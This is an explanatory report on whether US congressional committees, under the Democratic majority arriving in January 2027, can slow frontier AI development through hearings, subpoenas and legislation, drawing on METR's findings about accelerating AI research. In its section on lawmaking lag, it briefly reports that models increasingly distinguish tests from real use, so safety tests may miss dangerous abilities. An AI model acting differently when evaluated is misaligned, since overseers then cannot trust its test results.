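# Can Congressional Oversight Slow Private AI Development?

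## What is congressional oversight, and what would count as slowing AI?

Congressional oversight is Congress's work of gathering information about federal agencies and private parties and questioning them, as distinct from passing laws. House and Senate committees do most of it, through letters, hearings, staff interviews and subpoenas (legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, traces the practice to the 1790s, when a House committee investigated General Arthur St. Clair's defeat by a coalition of American Indian tribes.

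Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these systems and can start on the next one without a vote of Congress. In January 2027, Democrats take control of both chambers, and some of them want to question the companies' executives under oath. Whether questioning can slow the companies without a new law depends first on which stages of their work could be delayed.

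### From buying chips to release

Only a few American companies, called frontier developers, train such systems. When senior House Democrats wrote to the industry in October 2026, they addressed five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

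A developer starts a new model by ordering specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, and finding data centres with enough electricity to run them, often a year or more ahead. A cancelled order or a late grid connection does not affect models already in training, but it limits every later training run that would have used those chips.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of data. It can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Later training then makes the model useful. Staff show it examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, teaches it to write working code or carry out long tasks. A developer can run new rounds of later training on an old pretrained model, so models could still improve a good deal if only pretraining were halted.

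Before the public sees a model, the developer's employees test it for dangerous abilities and use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Taken far enough, the second use becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors, which may then do the same.

Release is the stage outsiders notice, when customers can use the model through an app or a paid API, or download it. It is also the easiest stage to postpone, but doing so may change the least. The company loses sales, but its staff still have the model and it keeps developing the successor in its data centres. Developers overlap all these stages, so one model can be in safety testing while another is in pretraining.

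### Does any of this need a licence?

A developer needs no general federal licence for any of these stages. American lawyers explain in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that no single comprehensive federal law governs the development or deployment of AI. Data centres still need local permits and power, and securities and consumer law applies to AI companies as it does to others. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws require developers to disclose information, but not to get a permit for training.

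The claim is weakest at the point of release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments of their models. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the word "voluntary" among the open questions, along with what counts as a frontier model and how the review would run. By October the government had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

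Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that two of its models, Mythos and Fable, needed export licences. An export licence controls who abroad may have a model, and a company can train models at home without a licence.

The leading companies have also made promises to the White House. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists four: internal controls, an internal team to run them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team. A company could keep all four without delaying its training. As of December 2026, then, nobody needs the federal government's permission to train a frontier model, but whether anyone needs permission to release one is less clear than the official wording suggests.

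### Oversight and legislation

The Congressional Research Service defines oversight as the "review, monitoring, and supervision" of federal agencies and programmes, but says the lessons in its manual generally apply to private companies too. A committee interested in AI can therefore question the developer or an agency that deals with the developer, such as the Commerce Department.

Unlike oversight, legislation requires both chambers to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or Congress to override a veto. A law could require a licence for large training runs, cap their computing power, or impose a waiting period before release, with penalties for companies that disobey.

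A committee can do none of those things on its own. It can make a chief executive explain under oath why the company trained a model, and demand the safety tests, but it cannot order the company to stop. Contempt of Congress, the offence of refusing a valid subpoena, punishes the withholding of information. A company that answers every question in full and keeps training at the same speed has complied. Oversight can therefore slow AI only through someone else's decision, whether that of the company, an investor, an agency, or Congress in a later vote.

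Oversight also depends on Congress knowing what to investigate. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress itself inspects a sample of what agencies do, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups raise complaints and then responds to them. They were writing about government agencies, but the distinction also fits AI companies reasonably well. Frontier AI has few fire alarms. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that federal law contains no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds something alarming in testing may therefore have no clear obligation to tell the federal government. A committee can hardly press for a pause in a training run it does not know about, and training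 is over by the time a model is released.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

The majority party holds most of the power within a committee. The majority-party chair can open official hearings and investigations. The ranking member, who leads the committee's minority, can do neither and cannot issue subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Minority members have a limited right to call their own witnesses at hearings, and in the House each can question a witness for up to five minutes. They can also ask for voluntary cooperation.

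The October letter to the five developers was a request of this kind. House Democrats, still in the minority, asked the companies to describe their security practices and report any unintended behavior by their AI tools. They wanted those reports within 48 hours of detection, according to the National Law Review. The signatories could not compel a reply.

A dispute over Nvidia in November showed the same limit. Republican chairs had arranged a private interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in an inquiry that touched on how the company's advanced chips had reached China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted a public hearing too. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that he could only issue a statement urging the Republican chair to hold one.

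The November 2026 midterm elections reverse these positions. Democrats won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, and CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* lists Republicans as favourites in both. Democrats also flipped nine Senate seats and will have a 56–44 majority there, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, Democrats will take over the committee chairs, the hearing calendar and the subpoena power. Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California, who helped lead the October letter, is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee.

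The change is larger in the House than in the Senate. The great majority of House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after telling or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, as of March 2026, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let their chairs do so. Other Senate chairs need either a committee vote or the consent of the ranking member, who will be a Republican from January. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2021) found that most committees in both chambers allowed subpoenas by majority vote. Each committee also has to adopt its rules in the first months of each new Congress, so a subpoena to an AI company in the first days of January is unlikely.

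President Trump stays in office, and the new majorities are too small to override a veto or end a Senate filibuster without Republican votes. That is one reason to expect a great deal of oversight, but it is unclear how much will concern the speed of AI development, because AI will have to compete with other subjects for hearing time. Democrats have promised early votes on health care and the cost of living, and CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports plans to investigate how the president's family has grown richer in office.

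Even within technology policy, oversight is not obviously aimed at the pace of AI development. The entries that Hendrix and Jackson logged between 24 November and 1 December concern Nvidia and its chief executive, Google's AI products in schools, and surveillance contractors for the Department of Homeland Security. None concerns how fast anyone trains a frontier model. The entries cover only one week, much of it taken up by the Nvidia affair, but more AI oversight is clearly not the same as pressure to slow down.

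### A delay or a slowdown

"Slowing AI" can mean a one-off delay or a lasting slowdown, and the two have very different effects. A one-off delay moves a training run or a release to a later date without changing the rate of progress afterward. A lasting slowdown lowers the rate of improvement for many months or years.

Suppose a developer's models improve at a steady pace, with progress measured in weeks of work at that pace. If the developer postpones a training run by six weeks and then carries on as before, it stays six weeks behind where it would have been. If its pace instead halves for two years, it makes 52 weeks of progress in 104 weeks and ends up 52 weeks behind. In general, a postponement of *d* weeks leaves a lag of *d* weeks, while a fall to a fraction *s* of the old pace for *T* weeks leaves a lag of (1 − *s*) × *T* weeks. The table assumes that the old pace returns after the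 two years.

| Weeks since the change | Lag after a six-week postponement | Lag after a halved pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 26 | 6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 52 | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 104 | 6 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 156 | 6 weeks | 52 weeks |

For the first three months, an observer might struggle to tell the two apart, but by the end of the second year the slowdown has set the developer back more than eight times as much.

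Real progress is not steady, and it may be closer to exponential if AI systems speed up research, so the lag is better measured in time than in test scores. If capability grows as *e*^(*gt*), with *t* in weeks, a six-week delay leaves the developer at *e*^(*g*(*t* − 6)). The gap in capability widens every week, but the developer remains six weeks behind. The lag can also shrink if, for example, a company that postpones a training run uses the six weeks to install more chips or fix its code. It may then finish the run faster than planned and make up the lost time by its next model.

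To count an episode as Congress slowing AI, we need to know what was delayed, by how long, whether the slowdown lasted, and whether Congress caused it.

It matters what was delayed, because a company can postpone a release without interrupting training, and a delay at one company may not hold back the whole frontier equally. If the leading developer waits six weeks but its closest rival is only four weeks behind, the frontier arrives at most four weeks late. The length of a delay is hard to establish because companies seldom publish their original plans, so outsiders usually rely on announced dates or leaks. One can tell whether a delay lasted only by looking at later models.

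Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. Models are often delayed for ordinary reasons, such as disappointing test results or a shortage of chips, so a delay that follows a hearing may have been coming anyway. The test is whether the company would have acted differently had Congress stayed silent, which is hard to judge because several pressures often arrive together. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, technology shares fell sharply. The Reuters report in Claims Journal attributed the fall to investors' fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and that the industry's enormous spending would not pay off. A developer that cut its chip orders the following month could have been reacting to either fear. The best evidence of which one would be in its internal papers, the kind of record a committee can subpoena.

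## Why does lawmaking lag behind AI development, and by how much?

A law can order a developer to stop, which oversight cannot, but Congress takes months or years to pass one, and training continues in the meantime. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law that governs it. Gary Marchant and colleagues popularised the term in a 2011 book. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, and pairs it with an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma.

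David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that governments can easily steer a technology in its early years but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and people's habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

Legislatures can be too slow, but Collingridge's point is that a fast one may act in ignorance. The European Union's AI Act ran into both problems. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and it came into force in August 2024. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European specialists on the Act in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). One recalled that the original risk categories could not handle general-purpose models well, so the final text covered those models partly under separate rules. Another observed that, even after years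 of drafting, many people thought the Act was rushed and premature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the same problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting may not produce that data. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities.

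Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a company that any new law would bind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that if current trends continue for only a year or two, AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, so AI could go from a toy to that level while one bill is pending. Amodei admits that Anthropic preferred to wait in 2023 and 2024, when it thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers and backed disclosure laws instead. He now wants binding rules and worries that the first official steps are at least a year behind the technology.

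Amodei has a commercial interest in how those rules turn out. His forecast of a year or two is disputed, but his claim about Congress is easier to check.

### How long a law takes

A member introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. The committee chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills get neither. A bill that gets through committee needs floor time, which the majority leadership controls, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The two chambers must then settle any differences before the bill goes to the president. Any bill still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

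Members introduced more than 16,000 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, and under 2 per cent (274) became law. More than 150 of the bills concerned AI, but none became law as a stand-alone act.

Three recent technology laws took between 50 days and 26 months to get from first bill to signature. The quickest required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it barred from American app stores. President Biden signed it in April 2024, 50 days after its introduction, as part of a foreign aid package. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without the subject's consent, took eleven months. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and the Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises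 American chip factories, took 26 months from the first bill in June 2020 to the law that funded it in August 2022.

All three figures measure the time until a bill was signed, but a law may not affect companies until much later. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave online platforms another year to set up a system for removing images, and Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law after its deadline passed in January 2025. The three cases also make Congress look faster than it is, because they leave out bills that never pass. The TikTok case shows that Congress can move in weeks when both parties see a security threat and a larger bill is about to pass anyway. It would be rash to assume that Congress would move as quickly to limit the country's most valuable companies.

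### How fast the models change

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's review of predictions for 2026. At that pace, a developer would release four new models in the time the TAKE IT DOWN Act took to pass. Anthropic can finish training models at even shorter intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of its unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

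The number of releases doesn't measure how much better each model is. The most widely used measure of improvement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that a model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

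Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve. The forecaster had guessed that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of 24 hours, so the gain from this one release made up more than a third of the increase needed to get from Opus 4.5 to that level.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days across models from 2019 onward, and every 130.8 days since 2023. On 20 November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its plot. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, gives the original doubling time as four months and describes some abilities as still improving exponentially. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,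 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

AI development may have sped up this year. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not surprise them.

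The public evidence comes from an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

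METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. Its evidence includes informal polls in which staff with the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress only roughly doubled, so self-rated productivity is a poor guide to it. METR also found no significant bottlenecks that would stop further gains within twelve months, but its view of them changed several times as more data came in.

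The finding could be too high for two other reasons. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note METR's warning that the speed-up may be confined to tasks a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its past progress. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on Epoch's own index, which Anthropic's is modeled on, rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. METR's baseline covers roughly the period after that acceleration, so a doubling in 2026 would come on top of it.

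### Putting the two speeds together

Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every *d* days. If it is *H* when a member introduces a bill, it will be *H* × 2^(*T*/*d*) when the president signs the bill *T* days later. Task length therefore grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) while Congress deliberates. The table applies both of METR's January doubling times to the three laws, as stand-ins for a future AI bill, and to a three-year case representing Amodei's "several years".

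| Legislative delay | Days (*T*) | Growth if *d* = 130.8 days | Growth if *d* = 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As for the TikTok law | 50 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| As for the TAKE IT DOWN Act | 335 | 5.9 times | 3.3 times |
| As for the CHIPS and Science Act | 790 | 66 times | 16 times |
| Three years | 1,095 | 331 times | 48 times |

Because *d* is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the growth factor over long delays. The lower end of METR's confidence interval for the faster rate is 107 days, which would raise the growth factor of 66 to 167. Halving *d* squares the growth factor, so the 5.9 for an eleven-month bill would become 35. The November assessment does not justify halving *d*, because METR found only that a test index was rising twice as fast at one company, and nobody has shown that growth in task length speeds up by the same proportion.

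A model with a time horizon 66 times as long is not 66 times as capable, because equal multiples can represent very different gains at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take thirty. Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than lengthening it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

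The larger numbers also exceed anything that has been measured. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set behind these doubling times. If we start from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, even the eleven-month row ends at about 70 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, and the human times come from people as new to the material as a freshly hired contractor. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly. According to Newsroom America, when the models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the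 models handle much shorter tasks in practice. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecast.

Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both results can be right. His evidence is still a good reason to treat the table as an upper range. Even under a slower trend, models would change a good deal during a two-year debate, and a bill based on what they could do at the start would describe products that customers had stopped using.

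### Does the lag matter as much as it seems?

A law falls behind only if progress changes what it regulates. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing intimate images without consent, and that harm is the same whichever model made the image. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, like the one Anthropic has proposed, falls behind sooner because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute.

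Older laws written in general terms already apply to AI companies. The federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices dates from 1938, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission used it against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. Neither case required Congress to pass an AI law. One expert surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues argued that regulation does not always lag innovation, and that its purpose is to set out values with which new technologies must align.

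That expert was in a small minority. In the first round of the survey, in 2024, 81 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave regulatory gaps. Nobody thought it unlikely. Only 22 people answered in that round, just two of them from industry, and they were thinking mainly of European governments. The survey shows what these specialists expected before the latest acceleration, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

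Asked what would make the AI Act future-proof, 84 per cent of the same experts rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important, compared with 61 per cent for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Ojanen and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which they say conflicted with European privacy law while the authorities did little about it. A broad rule was already in force, so faster lawmaking would not have helped.

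General laws are particularly weak at slowing AI development because liability and consumer protection work mostly after someone has suffered harm or read a misleading advertisement. A model still in training has no customers to deceive and usually no victims who could sue. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more careful about release, but a court is unlikely to halt a training run because the finished model might be dangerous. This gap in the law exists however many doublings the lag is.

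Some of the delay is deliberate. Bicameral votes and the president's veto make it hard for a temporary majority to use the state's power quickly, which Amodei concedes is usually for the best. Carvão and colleagues warn that hasty, detailed mandates in a new field risk writing early assumptions into law and limiting experiment. They also cite the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation tends to serve the companies it covers, because a few large firms have more to gain from shaping the rules than millions of consumers do. AI developers could easily influence a rushed bill, since they know the most about the subject and could supply the text.

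Delay protects the public from bad laws only if legislators learn about the technology in the meantime. How much they learn depends on who is there to explain it and what the companies let them see. While Congress waits, the companies' choices become established, and one of the European experts feared that the market would settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change later.

### Who explains the technology to Congress?

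In 1972 Congress created its own expert agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study the likely effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 reports before a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, partly to save money and partly because critics found its reports slow and duplicative. The criticism about speed had some basis, since a full assessment often took more than a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

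Several bodies now advise Congress on technology. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains policy options. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes technology assessments. Outside fellowships such as TechCongress place engineers and scientists in members' offices for about a year. A member can get a good explanation of how pretraining works from these advisers, but none of them works inside a frontier developer, where the most informative data on the pace of AI are held.

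In response to METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens within the developers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The steady acceleration shows up when METR adds the unreleased models.

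Congress is therefore already behind before anyone drafts a bill. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The public read that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, which is most of a doubling at the faster rate. The public could read it only because Anthropic had given METR access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that such access depends on company policy.

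Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Members of Congress, like other readers of the public version of the report, know METR's conclusion but cannot check most of the reasons for it. thezvi, taking up a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would not require a new law.

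## What can a committee legally compel an AI company to do?

A committee that wanted METR's unredacted report on Anthropic would probably start by asking for it. The Congressional Research Service describes informal contact between staff and voluntary document requests as most of the work in congressional investigations, though it goes unseen. Asking is quicker than compelling, and companies often comply at least in part.

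### From a letter to a subpoena

An inquiry usually opens with a letter that lists questions and sets a deadline. In August 2026, for example, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and gave it two weeks to reply, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. A company that ignores such a letter breaks no law. It may instead offer a briefing, in which its staff explain the subject to members or their aides, usually in private and without a transcript.

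If the briefing leaves gaps, the committee can ask for a transcribed interview, in which committee lawyers question one person, often for hours, while a stenographer records every word. Attendance is voluntary. The private interview arranged with Nvidia's Jensen Huang was a transcribed interview, and Hendrix and Jackson list another with the company's general counsel. A deposition is similar, but the witness testifies under oath and the committee can compel attendance with a subpoena.

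The House first gave its Oversight Committee standing authority to take depositions in 2007 and began extending that authority to other committees in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). In the Congress now ending, every standing committee except Rules has it. The House grants it to the other committees for two years at a time, so the new majority would have to renew theirs in January.

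Depositions suit a technical subject better than House hearings, where members question witnesses in five-minute turns. A lawyer who has read the company's documents can spend a morning asking an engineer how the company decided to start a training run. No member has to attend, and House rules give the majority and the minority equal time to ask questions.

Witnesses at a hearing testify in public, under rules that favour the committee. They cannot cross-examine each other or insist on presenting their own evidence, and in the House their lawyers may only advise them about their constitutional rights.

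A subpoena for documents covers existing records, so a committee can demand the results of every safety test a company has run on a model, but it cannot make the company run another. A developer that has promised confidentiality to a customer or an outside evaluator may ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives it legal cover to hand over the material.

A chair can skip the earlier steps and begin with a subpoena. A valid subpoena must follow the committee's rules, clearly identify what the committee wants, allow a reasonable time to comply and serve a valid legislative purpose, according to *Congressional Subpoenas* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Holland & Knight.

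### Where the power comes from, and where it stops

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that the power to make laws includes a power to compel people to supply information, because Congress cannot legislate wisely without it. The case grew out of a Senate inquiry into why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal. Daugherty's brother, a private citizen who ran a bank in Ohio, refused to testify. A lower court sided with the brother because it thought the Senate was putting the Attorney General on trial, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling.

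A committee may investigate anything on which Congress could pass a law. It does not need a pending bill, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) the Supreme Court accepted that an inquiry may produce nothing. Congress could plainly regulate frontier AI as interstate commerce, so a committee that asks how fast a company's models are improving should pass this test easily.

The test will still come up often in 2027. The Justice Department has invoked "legitimate legislative purpose" in letters to leading Democrats to resist investigations of President Trump and his aides, according to News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026). In the letters, the department also raised the possibility of criminal prosecution for aggressive oversight. An AI company could make the same argument about purpose, but its case would be weaker than the president's. In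 *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), which concerned House subpoenas for Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to examine a committee's reasons more closely when it wants a president's personal papers. The Congressional Research Service reads that stricter test as tailored to presidents.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1950s address the rights of private witnesses. John Watkins and Lloyd Barenblatt had each refused to answer questions about Communists from the House Un-American Activities Committee. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court threw out Watkins's contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating and how its questions bore on that subject. Lawyers call this requirement pertinence. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court weighed Barenblatt's freedom of speech and association against Congress's need for the information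 and ruled against him 5–4. A developer might argue that its choice of training data is protected speech, but the Court has never used the First Amendment to strike down a congressional subpoena.

The Court also wrote in *Watkins* that Congress is not a law enforcement or trial agency, and that members may not investigate merely to punish someone. It repeated in *Mazars* that Congress cannot use subpoenas for law enforcement.

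A committee cannot order a company to stop training a model or to withhold one from the public. Only a court or an agency applying some other law could do that. If a committee demanded a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), it would at most receive a copy, and the company could keep using the original.

### What can a developer withhold?

Trade secrecy, an AI company's most obvious objection, gives it little legal protection against a committee's demands. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officials from disclosing confidential business information, but the Congressional Research Service finds no sign that Congress meant the law to apply to itself. Federal courts have also held that private parties cannot withhold documents from Congress just because a law restricts public disclosure. In practice, the company and the committee negotiate, and the committee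 may accept redactions or agree to read the most sensitive documents in private.

The company has good reason to bargain hard, because it may never get back confidential documents it hands over. In *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Tatel (2017) wrote for a federal appeals court that judges could not order a Senate subcommittee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing documents it had obtained for a legislative purpose. The opinion relies on the separation of powers, including the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work. The same court had earlier protected a House subcommittee's right to use tobacco company papers that a paralegal had stolen.

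If Anthropic is right that METR's redacted evidence could help its rivals, a committee that published the evidence to slow AI development could speed it up instead.

It is less clear whether a committee can compel a company to hand over communications with its lawyers. Courts created attorney-client privilege, and Congress has long maintained that its committees can decide for themselves whether to respect it, though they often do. In *Mazars* the Supreme Court remarked that witnesses have "long been understood" to keep such privileges, but it did not have to decide the point. A developer that puts its lawyers in charge of investigating a dangerous incident might therefore have an uncertain claim to secrecy before a committee, even if its claim would be strong in court.

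Executives can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, but a corporation has no such right. The committee can vote by two-thirds to seek a court order that compels an executive to testify and bars prosecutors from using the answers.

Officials can classify only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, so a company cannot shield its research by calling it dangerous. But the results of a national security test run by a federal agency could well be classified. Members of Congress do not need security clearances to see such material, but their aides do. The Congressional Research Service concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal ground for withholding information from Congress, though it gives agencies practical reasons to insist on secure rooms and closed sessions. A developer that works with federal testers could not claim executive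 privilege for itself either. Holland & Knight report that an appeals court held in July 2026, in *United States v. Navarro*, that only the president or someone the president authorises can invoke the privilege.

A company that answers a committee must answer truthfully. A witness who deliberately lies under oath about something material commits perjury. Knowingly making a false statement in a committee's investigation is a crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. This probably covers interviews with staff as well as hearings. The false-statement law applies to investigations under a committee's authority, so it may not have covered replies to the House minority's October letter.

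False-statement law makes it risky for an executive to claim that a model passed a test it failed, but it does much less to hold a company to its plans. If a chief executive testifies that the company intends to delay a training run until the spring, and the board honestly changes its mind a week later, the executive has not lied to Congress.

### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House hearing that without enforcement, a subpoena would be no more than "a formalized request". A company that receives a subpoena usually cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. To challenge the subpoena, the company has to refuse to comply and then raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce it.

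If a committee subpoenaed documents from METR instead of Anthropic, Anthropic might be able to sue METR to stop it from handing them over. Anthropic could therefore get to court earlier than if the committee had subpoenaed it directly.

The best-known way to enforce a subpoena is a criminal referral. Under an 1857 law, the committee reports a witness's refusal to comply to the full House or Senate, which in practice votes on whether to send the case to a federal prosecutor. Wilfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. A conviction punishes the witness but does not necessarily get the committee the documents it requested.

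A chamber may also refuse to back its own committee. In 1971, CBS president Frank Stanton declined to hand over unused film from a documentary about the Pentagon. The House Commerce Committee voted 25–13 for contempt, but the full House sent the matter back to the committee after members objected that a contempt citation would intimidate the press.

Even after a successful contempt vote, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it will answer to President Trump until January 2029. CBS News' *DOJ asks to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal charges* reports that in February 2026 the department moved to dismiss the case against Bannon, a former Trump adviser, even though a jury had convicted him. He had already served about four months in prison for defying the House committee that investigated the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. An AI executive on good terms with the White House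 might reasonably discount the risk of prosecution. But the threat can still work. Bill and Hillary Clinton agreed to give depositions in early 2026, shortly before the House was due to consider holding them in contempt.

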